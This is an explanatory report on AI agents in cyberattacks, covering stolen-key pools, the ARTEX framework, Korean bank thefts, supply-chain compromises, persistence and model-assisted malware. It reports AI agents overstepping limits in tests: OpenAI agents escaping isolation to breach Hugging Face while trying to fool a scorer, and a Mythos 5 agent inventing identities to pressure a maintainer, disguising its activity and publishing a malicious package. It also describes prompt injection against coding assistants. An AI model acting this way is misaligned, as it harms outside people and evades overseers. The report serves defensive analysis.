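Some attackers are building stores of stolen credentials to manage over a longer period. The Google Threat Intelligence Group found a server, left open to the internet, that held a framework called Recon and instruction and memory files for agents. Soon afterwards, the open directory became a working dashboard that sorted, tested and managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. Google's researchers see this as a shift from infostealers, malicious programs that infect a computer and copy its saved passwords, to agents that search other people's servers for secrets.

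The 23,800 secrets don't represent 23,800 victims, because one carelessly handled settings file can contain a dozen keys. Some of the secrets have presumably stopped working, since the framework tests them. The dashboard is worrying mainly because it keeps testing, so Recon's operator can see which secrets still work. An old list of stolen passwords, by comparison, loses value as people change them.

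### Stolen keys that pay for more theft

Agents need a model to run on, and Google's researchers say the price of advanced models and computing power is one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI, Help Net Security reports. An attacker can avoid this cost by stealing a key, the string of characters that a program sends to a model provider to identify the customer to bill.

Amazon described an operation built on this idea on 13 November 2026. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, ARTEX agents spent about a month looking for AI applications that were open to the internet and contained keys. They extracted each key, checked that it worked and added it to a shared pool. They then used the pooled keys to pay for the model requests they needed to find more keys. The most attractive targets were gateways, programs through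 which a company's staff reach several AI providers, because one gateway can hold keys for all of them.

An operation like this pays for itself if

v > c

where v is the average value of the model use that a stolen key provides before its owner cancels it, and c is the average cost of the tokens that agents spend to obtain a working key. Each dollar of tokens then brings back v/c dollars. In the Cairn campaign against shopping sites, the hacker spent about $50 in tokens per site breached. If a working key cost the same and gave $200 of use, which is an invented figure, every dollar would bring back four. If the key's owner had capped spending at $30, the thief would lose money on it. Growth also slows when the agents have found the easy targets and c begins to rise.

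The operators told their agents to work through countries in a fixed sequence, prefer companies' live sites to personal projects, and grade each credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to. Some instructions ruled out targets in mainland China and government websites. Amazon has moderate confidence that the operators were separate groups connected to China, based partly on these exclusions and on the language and time zones in the records. A criminal could imitate all of these clues, though few would have expected Amazon to read the instructions.

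Amazon could read the agents' working memory because the agents included it in requests to Amazon's decoys, which posed as services for reaching language models. The attackers presumably mistook the decoys for real gateways and began running their agents through them.

The records are therefore the agents' own account of what they did. They list hundreds of targets, but Amazon doesn't claim that the agents breached them all, and Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* notes that it couldn't verify every outcome. Claude's false claims to GTG-1002 are a good reason for caution. But the agents tested the keys, so their record of which ones worked is probably more reliable than their other claims.

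Cloudflare, an internet company that investigated related incidents, also saw someone use a stolen key to make about 400 requests in an hour, trying to copy databases. The key had no limit on how often or from where it could be used, but Cloudflare didn't confirm that any of the requests returned data.

Thieves can also sell access to language models. Red Sky Alliance, a threat intelligence company, describes a marketplace on Telegram and Discord that resold access to more than 30 model providers. Researchers linked it to over 35,000 attack sessions. A request made with a stolen but valid credential looks the same to the provider as one from the customer, so the victim has trouble noticing the misuse and may first learn of it from an unusual bill.

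A case that Sysdig, a cloud security firm, investigated combined several of these steps. The attacker found working AWS credentials in the victim's publicly accessible storage, then used the victim's account to run language models and start machines with specialised AI chips. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* reports that the attacker went from first entry to full administrative control in under ten minutes. Sysdig inferred that a language model had helped, partly because the attacker tried to reach accounts that didn't exist, including some whose numbers were just digits in ascending or descending order. AWS replied that its services had worked as designed and blamed the open storage. AWS is right about the cause, but such a mistake might once have gone unexploited for weeks, and this attacker took control of the account in minutes.

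Attackers are paying more attention to AI systems in general. Clubic reports that AWS's decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, while attempts against all other technology rose by only 80%. Because the targets were decoys, these figures measure attackers' interest, not their success. AWS thinks the attackers mostly want cloud credentials and somewhere to run their own models for free. Computertrends reports that the agent that attacked the AWS decoy asked for one such credential, a key to Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models.

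### The South Korean thefts

On 1 October 2026, South Korean financial firms began to report a series of data thefts. Within days, the count had reached seven firms and more than 67,000 people, according to *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (The Korea Times, 2026). By 14 October, the regulator had counted 16 firms and about 100,000 records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). The FBI still used the outdated figure of about 67,000 people in its November alert on ARTEX.

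Early figures show that the losses were uneven across firms. Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks* also reports how long three of the banks took to detect the theft.

| Firm | People or records affected | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Yegaram Savings Bank | About 40,000 customers | – |
| Shinhan Bank | 25,727 customers | 15 hours 26 minutes |
| Welcome Savings Bank | Up to 2,200 corporate customer records | – |
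| KB Kookmin Bank | 119 customers | 67 hours 41 minutes |
| Hana Bank | 89 customers | 41 hours 44 minutes |
| BNK Busan Bank | 11 outside developers | – |

Yegaram and Shinhan account for more than 95% of the people and records in the table. Shinhan detected the theft fastest of the three banks but lost by far the most data. KB Kookmin took more than four times as long to detect it and lost data on 119 people. Three banks are too few to establish a pattern, but the size of the losses here probably depended more on what the attackers found in the system they entered than on how long they stayed. Staff at Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank detected attempts but confirmed no leak.

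The attackers repeatedly probed systems for employees, outside contractors and loan agents, and mostly avoided the banks' core systems. The systems they probed had weaker protection but still gave access to customer data. The stolen information included names, contact details, resident registration numbers, incomes and loan limits. The chairman of the Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator, said there was no sign that the attackers had data they could use directly for payments.

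The thieves could still use the stolen data for fraud. A caller who knows that a customer applied for a loan last week, and for how much, can pose as the bank, claim to have a decision on the application, and ask the customer to install a malicious app. Customers can't easily change their income or loan history the way they can change a stolen password. The thieves could also use a language model to match each victim with a suitable story, though nobody has reported that they did.

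Investigators found traces of ARTEX on a server that they believe the attackers used. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, told the newspaper that people could hardly have attacked so many firms within days and that AI involvement was "highly likely". The regulator's chairman said only that he could not rule it out. The traces and the speed of the attacks are reasonable evidence that agents did some of the work, particularly finding weak entry points, but they don't show that agents chose or copied the data. The attackers also seem to have tried passwords from earlier leaks, which doesn't require AI.

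The October coverage does not identify the attackers. According to The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), ARTEX is in Chinese, but Lim warned against blaming China on that basis because anyone can download such tools. By 8 October, regulators had reviewed 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130 of them, so the attackers had many other potential targets.

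### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents stole data from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any criminal directing them. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet during the tests.

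The agents began with publicly exposed credentials. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used such credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to gain more and more access. They went from one machine to administrative control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

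OpenAI's technical report lists what they reached and took:

- They ran their own code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets.
- They downloaded four private code repositories.
- They took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, its internal network and its staff messaging system.
- They copied some private data, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account that belonged to a cybersecurity test.

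The agents moved some of the private data through public pages on Hugging Face itself. Defenders who watch only for unusual destinations could miss this, because Hugging Face's systems are built to handle uploads.

Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. One Sol agent took over a machine with a technique that another agent had already used, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get further. A second Sol agent used a credential it found on the agents' shared message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. This sharing made weaker agents more dangerous, because they could use credentials they couldn't have stolen themselves.

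OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started never joined the attack, though many may never have found the message board.

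METR concludes that the main motive for the attack was to find out how the test's automated scorer worked and how to fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer. METR also concludes that agents joined in although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. The early explanation, before METR's report, was that the agents wanted to cheat by finding the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) reported in late July, a month before METR, that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers and may not have considered this cheating.

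METR's account is better evidence than the early reports because its investigators could study about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. But they had only six days at OpenAI's offices and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI's report also mentions that the agents under investigation expected to find solutions at Hugging Face, so some may well have been looking for answers. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never switched on the check that these agents feared, so they could have submitted the answers they already had.

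A criminal would have wanted much of what the agents took, especially the credentials and private code, but the agents had no use for it beyond their test. The case is therefore strong evidence that current agents can find and steal private data from a real company, but it gives little indication of how well they would identify data worth selling.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and made it public on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's staff did not look into what the agents had been doing until after a security alert on 19 July. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in.

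## Reaching many victims through trusted software and suppliers

### What Tarnbeck trusts

When an agent attacks companies one at a time, each one adds to the attacker's costs. At the Cairn campaign's average of about $50 in tokens per site breached, another 300 victims would cost roughly $15,000. A supply-chain compromise avoids most of that cost because a single break-in at a supplier can give access to many of its customers.

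Tarnbeck, which supplies the waterworks, has suppliers of its own. Like many companies its size, it pays an outside IT firm, known as a managed service provider, to run its office computers. The firm needs administrator access at all hours and uses one remote-management program for all its clients, so anyone who takes over that program can control every client's machines. The Record reports that in 2021 the REvil ransomware gang compromised 60 direct customers of Kaseya, which makes such a program, and then hit around 1,500 businesses further down the chain, or about 25 for each direct customer.

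Tarnbeck's pump-monitoring program also relies on dozens of free packages, which are pieces of ready-made code that volunteers and companies publish in public indexes. Packages often include other packages, and many build systems download new versions automatically, so a malicious release can spread before anyone has read it. On 31 March 2026, attackers tampered with Axios, a popular package that programs use to send web requests. Microsoft found that two newly published versions downloaded material from the attackers' server.

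Coding assistants are a newer risk. They read bug reports, documentation and other people's code, and the model receives all of this as text alongside the programmer's instructions. An attacker can hide an instruction in a bug report and hope that the assistant follows it, a trick called prompt injection. The damage depends on what the assistant has permission to do. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* described a weakness in the version of Claude Code that works inside GitHub. When the assistant processed content from untrusted outsiders, it could expose the secrets that a project's automated build and release steps use.

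### Review, publishing rights and signatures

An attacker could try to plant a backdoor in Tarnbeck's monitoring program without breaking into Tarnbeck, by submitting a change (on GitHub, a pull request) to one of the free packages the program includes. One of the package's maintainers reads the change and decides whether to accept it. If they do, a build system turns the code into a new version of the package, and somebody with publishing rights uploads it to the index. Tarnbeck's programmers include the new version in their next update, Tarnbeck signs the update, and the waterworks install it.

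Review is mainly where a person considers what the code does. It works only if the maintainer has time to ask why the change is there and is suspicious enough to do so. An agent can write plausible changes and polite explanations for hundreds of projects with little effort, but maintainers still have to read them one by one.

An attacker who steals publishing credentials can skip review, because the index accepts a release from anyone who has them. Agents are well suited to looking for such credentials. Microsoft has described an agent that took five minutes to go from searching GitHub for secrets to taking data from a victim's Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine reports that, according to the FBI, ARTEX has also used exposed cloud credentials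 to alter systems that distribute iPhone apps. This doesn't show that a malicious app reached anyone's phone.

A digital signature proves that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. It stops an outsider from replacing Tarnbeck's update on its way to the waterworks. But if the backdoor is already in the code, Tarnbeck signs it along with everything else. A signature also doesn't prove that the signer is honest. In February 2026, Microsoft saw phishing campaigns spread malware signed with an Extended Validation certificate, a type that requires extra checks on the company applying for it.

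### The ConnectWise compromise

In October 2026, attackers reached hundreds of organisations through a supplier without changing any software. The American company ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers and says more than 100,000 of them use its platform. Its Cloud Backup product copies their clients' emails, files and chats so the clients can recover them after an accident or attack.

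Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) explains that an administrator at each client approves the backup app, which gives the app its own identity in that client's Microsoft 365 account. The app can then read and write data without anyone signing in. The attackers had stolen the one credential that proved the app's identity to every organisation that had approved it.

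Code review and signing offered no protection here because there was no new code to check. The relevant human check was the administrator's approval, which may have happened years earlier. The administrator meant to trust ConnectWise, but the approval covered anyone who held the credential.

The security firm Huntress saw the attackers use it between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC on 15 October. The sign-ins came from an address at a hosting company, whereas the real app connects from Microsoft's cloud. By the next day, Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 organisations.

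In each of two compromised organisations that Huntress examined closely, a ConnectWise app gave itself the most powerful administrator role and then added new credentials to a few other trusted apps, according to ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*. In one case, the attackers added these credentials within about five minutes, and one of the apps was Huntress's own security product. The new credentials were valid until 2028, so they would have kept working after ConnectWise cancelled the stolen credential.

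Huntress also saw ConnectWise apps give themselves administrator roles at about 50 other organisations. The software signature on those events matched ConnectWise's own apps, so the company's automation may have been responsible. ConnectWise hadn't confirmed this, but counting all 50 as break-ins could greatly overstate the damage.

On 21 October, Microsoft attributed the compromise to Storm-0940, a Chinese state-aligned group it has tracked since 2021. ConnectWise accepted this attribution, based partly on information from Microsoft. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the attribution.

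### Attempted sign-ins and actual access

The FBI said in its 13 November alert that the compromise had given access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. A tenant is one organisation's separate area within Microsoft 365. Three weeks earlier, Microsoft had said only that the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in to more than 2,250 tenants", in a blog post quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*. The FBI later adopted similar wording, referring to "attempted authentication", Yeni Şafak reports.

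The 2,250 are therefore the organisations where the attackers tried to sign in. Nobody has published a total for those they entered. Huntress found almost 1,000 tenants with sign-in activity from the attackers' address, and more than 300 of these sign-ins succeeded. If the same share held for all 2,250, about 700 sign-ins would have succeeded, but the tenants Huntress could see may not be typical.

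iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* describes a separate wave of sign-in attempts against 16 tenants in policy, national security, trade and critical minerals. The attempts failed, mostly because the targets didn't use ConnectWise and so had never approved the app. The attackers presumably wanted those organisations in particular, but a supplier's credential only helps against the supplier's customers. Supply-chain compromise is therefore more useful for reaching many organisations than for reaching a specific one.

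Even a successful sign-in doesn't prove that the attackers stole data. The stolen credential made it possible to read and change emails, files and chats, but Microsoft cautioned that the attackers hadn't necessarily accessed or copied any customer's data. ConnectWise found no evidence that they had accessed the stored backups. That finding offers customers little reassurance, because their live mailboxes and files were more exposed than the backups.

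Huntress saw the sign-ins in the ConnectWise attack arrive a few seconds apart, over more than two hours. Microsoft's post gives a much higher rate, 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, which several news reports repeat as the speed of the attack. At that rate, the attackers would have tried one sign-in at each of the 2,250 tenants in 47 seconds.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* suggests that the 2,900 attempts a minute came from a password-spraying campaign, in which attackers try common passwords on many accounts. Between 10 and 14 October, Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 such attempts on 327 accounts at eight organisations, and all of them failed. The sign-in attempts with ConnectWise's stolen credentials were separate and slower, at more than 200 in just under four minutes at one point, but some of them worked.

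### What ARTEX did for the attackers

Microsoft says that ARTEX sped up Storm-0940's scanning and reconnaissance, password spraying, and abuse of apps that customers had already approved. The password spraying achieved nothing. Almost 98% of the attempts ran into locked accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*.

The attack on ConnectWise's customers succeeded because the attackers had a stolen credential, and nobody has explained publicly how they got it. Agents may have found it, or a person may have stolen it by conventional means and given it to the agents. There is no public evidence that AI stole it. This is the most important gap in the case because the credential gave the attackers a way to reach every customer, so stealing it was probably the hardest part of the operation.

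It is also unclear how much the later steps needed a language model. Microsoft attributes the sign-ins to AI agents. Huntress, working from the logs, thought the fixed order and regular timing pointed to "a script working from a target list". Both could be right, because an agent can write a script and run it. But once an attacker has a working credential and a list of tenants, an ordinary program can try them all. Agents would help more after the sign-in, because each organisation has different apps and roles, but Huntress found much the same procedure in both of the organisations it examined.

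The case is therefore good evidence that a state-aligned group has used agents in a real supply-chain attack, but it does little to show that the attack would have failed or been much smaller without them.

The compromise also created a great deal of work for the victims, because the attackers could try thousands of organisations from one list and each one had to be investigated separately. ConnectWise cancelled the credential and suspended its backup service, which left customers unable to restore their own data for a time. Cancelling the credential didn't undo changes the attackers had already made, and ConnectWise couldn't tell customers whether the attackers had got in because it can't see inside their tenants. Each service provider had to check its own tenant and every client's tenant for new credentials and administrators.

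### TeamPCP and AI software as a target

In early 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP carried out a different kind of supply-chain attack, against the tools that programmers use. In late March, it claimed responsibility for compromising several popular GitHub projects, including Trivy, which checks software for known flaws, and LiteLLM, a gateway to several AI providers.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that TeamPCP got into software projects through compromised Python packages and malicious pull requests, then hid a program called SANDCLOCK in the projects' code. When a company's build system used that code, SANDCLOCK copied secrets from the system, such as AWS keys and GitHub tokens. TeamPCP made money from these secrets by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs.

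A build system is a good place to steal secrets because it needs many of them. The system that tests and releases Tarnbeck's monitoring program may hold keys to the company's code, cloud account and publishing account. A security scanner like Trivy usually runs inside the build system, so a malicious version would run where the keys are kept. A GitHub token stolen there might also let the thief alter another project and expose its users.

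LiteLLM also holds keys for AI services, and Google's researchers warn that its compromise could expose many companies' keys. They also warn that an intruder who gains access to a company's own AI systems could use them to search for sensitive documents and copy them out. Tarnbeck's internal assistant might already have permission to read the bids and pump designs, in which case the intruder could find them with much less work. The researchers don't report that TeamPCP used a victim's AI systems this way.

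Google's account of TeamPCP's campaign doesn't mention any use of AI agents by the group, although the campaign involved AI software and happened in the same months as several agent attacks. The campaign shows that AI software is a valuable target and that people can carry out large supply-chain attacks by conventional means.

Attackers can also target agents by tampering with the add-ons that extend them. OpenClaw is an agent that users allow to run commands and read files on their computers. Its add-ons are called skills. In February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, reported security risks in these skills. Google's researchers saw attackers distribute malicious packages disguised as skills, with hidden routines that ran unauthorised commands. OpenClaw has since arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill before it is published in its public marketplace.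 These automated scans may miss a harmful instruction written in ordinary language that looks like part of the skill's job.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack without being asked to while AISI was testing seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test in 10 of the 122 runs.

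AISI counted 19 such actions across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. Mythos 5 therefore went outside the test in about 21% of its 43 runs, compared with about 3% of Sol's 35 runs.

These percentages are not good estimates of how often the models would do this independently. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. AISI also says most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity, so an unusual decision by one agent could have affected several later runs.

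In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It went about this in several steps:

- It researched the people who maintained the project.
- It submitted a pull request containing the malicious code.
- It created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change.
- When somebody challenged the request in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

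The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their coding assistants to run the contents. One member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. In other places, the agent planted instructions for any AI system that might read them. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although it says some actions had a limited effect.

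The agent tried to make refusal socially awkward for the maintainer by inventing people who supported its change. If it had only submitted bad code, it would have depended on the maintainer missing the problem. Human attackers also have reason to invent supporters, but keeping several false identities consistent takes effort, and an agent can write for all of them at any hour.

AISI thinks the agent did all this to solve the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. This resembles the Hugging Face case, in which many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks. But some of AISI's agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI hadn't told the agents to stay away from real people, because it hadn't thought that necessary.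 AISI is unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, which makes it hard to know how a model would behave outside a test.

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. For the three days before that, the main obstacle to the agent was the caution of strangers who didn't know they were part of a test. AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases.

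### A package that needed nobody's approval

Two days after AISI stopped its test, Anthropic disclosed that an agent had gotten further. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public index for Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic traced this and other break-ins to badly configured tests dating back to April.

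Both cases involve the same model, so the different routes, rather than differences in ability, probably explain why one attempt failed and the other worked. To change an existing project, the agent had to persuade a maintainer, whereas anyone with an account can publish a new package on PyPI without anyone else's approval.

However, a new package starts with no users and has to attract people or automated systems that will run it, while an established package reaches everyone who already depends on it. Fifteen systems is a small number for a supply-chain attack, and several of them could belong to one organisation. Still, the code ran on computers outside the test, so this agent completed a step that AISI's agent never reached.

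In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of fully simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

### How far agents have got against real targets

The evidence is strongest for steps where a computer accepts a credential or file without a person's approval. Agents have found secrets in public code and used them to take data from a company's store of keys. They have also published a malicious package that ran on other people's computers. If Microsoft is right about Storm-0940, agents have also used a supplier's stolen credentials to sign in to customers' accounts.

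No agent has been seen getting malicious code into an established project or a supplier's signed update, the step that would give agents the widest reach. AISI's agent tried but failed because a maintainer refused. In the ConnectWise case, the agents used existing access, and it isn't known whether an agent had obtained it.

One refusal is a thin basis for confidence in human review. An attacker doesn't need to persuade a particular maintainer if many packages would serve the purpose. Suppose that maintainers refuse a malicious change 95% of the time, an invented figure, and that an agent approaches 50 projects whose decisions are independent. The chance that at least one accepts is

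1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

In practice, the maintainers' decisions wouldn't be fully independent. A maintainer who spots a malicious change can report the account to GitHub and warn other projects, which would lower the agent's chances elsewhere. The agent in AISI's test had already considered coming back under another name if that happened.

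## Keeping access and staying unnoticed

### What lasting access requires

A spy who wants to read Tarnbeck's bids for the next two years needs lasting access, called persistence, while a thief can leave for good after copying its customer records. Chinese state groups mainly want long-term, stealthy access to rival governments and critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*. Many experts also think China is preparing to disrupt essential services in a war.

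The spy first needs a way back in other than the original route. If they entered through a flaw in the old file-transfer server, Tarnbeck may patch that flaw next week without knowing anyone had used it.

Intruders also have to maintain their access, because companies replace servers, tokens expire, and updates overwrite files that an intruder has changed. Someone has to check that the access still works and repair it if it doesn't, and every visit adds entries to Tarnbeck's logs.

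The third requirement is restraint, meaning taking few actions that someone could notice. Suppose each action inside the network has a 0.5% chance, an invented figure, of making someone suspicious. Ten actions would then carry a 5% chance, and the 94 actions that the agent in the AWS decoy took in under 13 minutes would carry a 38% chance.

Waiting is easy for an agent because a scaffold can start it once a week and use no tokens in between, so one operator could keep access to dozens of companies. Judging what is normal at Tarnbeck is harder. A person who has watched the network for a month may know that backups run at 2 a.m. and that nobody in sales opens the engineering folder. An agent has this information only if it recorded it on an earlier visit and the scaffold supplies those notes again.

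### Ways back in and the traces they leave

| Way back in | How it works | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and tokens | The intruder creates a user, login key or token, or keeps a stolen one that still works | A credential that no employee requested, or sign-ins from an unusual place |
| Web shell | A hidden program on a web server accepts the intruder's requests | An unfamiliar file, or a website that starts programs it never needed before |
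| Implant | A malicious program on a computer contacts the intruder's server for instructions | A new start-up entry, and regular connections to an unknown address |
| Altered configuration | The intruder changes the settings of legitimate software so that it works for them | A changed setting, and familiar software behaving in a new way |

A careful intruder leaves more than one of these because they fail for different reasons. If Tarnbeck rebuilds the portal's server, a web shell there disappears, but a stolen administrator's password still works. Changing passwords doesn't remove the web shell.

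Agents have already taken part in operations that left such access behind. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) covers 25 operations that Unit 42 traced to Chinese-speaking users of Cairn, the system behind the attacks on shopping sites. At a semiconductor company, a guessed password led to new administrator accounts and a long-lasting token. Each operation lasted between 20 minutes and a little over 50 hours, so they show that an agent-run intrusion can create a way back in, but not that anyone could still use it months later.

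Attackers can sometimes keep access without any upkeep because the victim has not changed old credentials. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes an intrusion at a Greek government body by Vapor Panda, a Chinese-linked espionage group that uses ARTEX. The operator gave the agent a file from 2022 that contained keys to the mail server, and the organisation had probably not changed the keys since. The agent worked out how to use them, forged an administrator's token and read mailboxes.

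Setting up persistence doesn't require a language model. In October 2026, somebody published a tampered version of the Claude Code extension for code editors, which was available to users of the Cursor editor for about 11 hours. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), fixed code in the extension ran as soon as the editor loaded it. The code added the attacker's login key to the programmer's computer, opened a connection to the attacker's server and created a start-up entry to survive a restart, in some cases with a name that resembled ordinary system software. It retried a lost connection about once a minute, so it wasn't especially quiet.

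An agent therefore adds little when an intruder first installs a backdoor on a familiar type of computer. It could add more on an unfamiliar system, or when a way in stops working and the intruder has to find another.

### MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE and the changed settings file

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) uses the name MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE for the suspected North Korean group that lured cryptocurrency staff to fake meeting sites. The group used Claude Code, an AI tool, to spread its malware inside companies. Help Net Security reports that the group got into internal code repositories, the shared stores where programmers keep their work, and edited the settings files for Claude Code. When a programmer then started Claude Code in one of those projects, the tool downloaded a backdoor called SOMBERMEME.

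*Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a backdoor that required no flaw in Claude Code. A project's settings file can contain commands that run automatically, for example when a session starts. Anthropic intends teams to store this file with their code so that everyone has the same settings. Anyone who can edit the project can therefore run a command on the computer of every colleague who opens it in Claude Code.

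This could survive an ordinary clean-up. If Tarnbeck found the backdoor on a programmer's laptop and replaced the laptop, the programmer might copy the project onto the new one, start Claude Code and infect that one too. The infection would keep returning until somebody removed the command from the settings file.

The change leaves a trace because repositories normally record who edited each file and when. But a reviewer who reads every line of Tarnbeck's pump-monitoring code may pay little attention to an assistant's settings. The group also created GitHub access tokens and named them after Microsoft Copilot, so anyone checking the token list would see a familiar product name.

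The group used AI for its recruiter profiles, but no model had to decide to download the backdoor. Claude Code ran a command from a file, as any program with automatic start-up commands would. The attackers benefited because programmers trust the tool and run it every day. Cornelißen notes that Google hasn't published the exact type of command or any technical signs of SOMBERMEME, so other companies can inspect their settings files but have little information to help them find the backdoor itself on their computers.

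TeamPCP, the criminal group that compromised Trivy and LiteLLM, has used similar hiding places. Its Dustmaker malware puts files in the hidden folders that coding assistants keep inside a project, or alters existing ones. GTIG says this helps the malware blend into developer "noise", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

### Malware that consults a model while it runs

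Most malware carries all its instructions or receives them from the attacker's server. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had started using AI-enabled malware in active operations, including programs that change their behaviour while running.

PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor first identified by the security firm ESET, is the clearest example of a model helping malware persist on a device. The malware must navigate menus to pin itself in the phone's list of recent apps, and a fixed script would presumably fail on phones with different layouts. PROMPTSPY instead uses a small version of the agent loop. It sends Gemini a description of the screen and a goal, Gemini returns an action and a position, such as a tap on a particular button, and the malware simulates the gesture. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the goal comes from a separate part of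 the program, so the developers probably meant to use the same module for other tasks on the phone.

PROMPTSPY uses conventional code for its other methods of staying on the phone. If the owner tries to uninstall the app, PROMPTSPY places an invisible layer over the "Uninstall" button so that taps have no effect. It can replay a recorded PIN or unlock pattern to get back into the phone. Its operators can restart it through an ordinary Android messaging service when the phone has been idle, and can give it new server addresses if defenders block the old ones.

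Gemini therefore made one part of PROMPTSPY more adaptable, but it also made the malware depend on Google, which can cut off its access. The operators had prepared for this by making it possible to replace the Gemini keys remotely. Google disabled the assets behind the operation, and its checks found no app containing PROMPTSPY in its official store.

Other malware uses a model to change its own code. Antivirus programs often look for signatures, which are patterns from malware already analysed, and code that a model has just written may not match any of them. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, HONESTCUE gets code for its second stage from Gemini, and that code runs further malware in memory without leaving a file on the disk. The model writes the code, but running it this way depends on an ordinary Windows programming feature. When GTIG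 described HONESTCUE in early 2026, it hadn't linked the malware to any campaign and thought that one person or a small group was testing it.

Rewriting a program's code also doesn't hide what the program does. If HONESTCUE's next stage contacts an unknown server every hour, those connections still appear in Tarnbeck's network logs, however its code is written.

In February 2026, researchers at the security company Socket found a campaign called SANDWORM_MODE that spread through at least 19 malicious packages in npm, an index of JavaScript code. The malware included a component designed to use a model on the victim's own computer to rename parts of the malware's code and add junk to it, but the developers had switched this component off. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) also reports that the second stage of the malware waited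 48 hours, plus a random delay of up to another 48, before it started. The malware used a timer for this delay, which is more predictable than a model and uses much less computing power.

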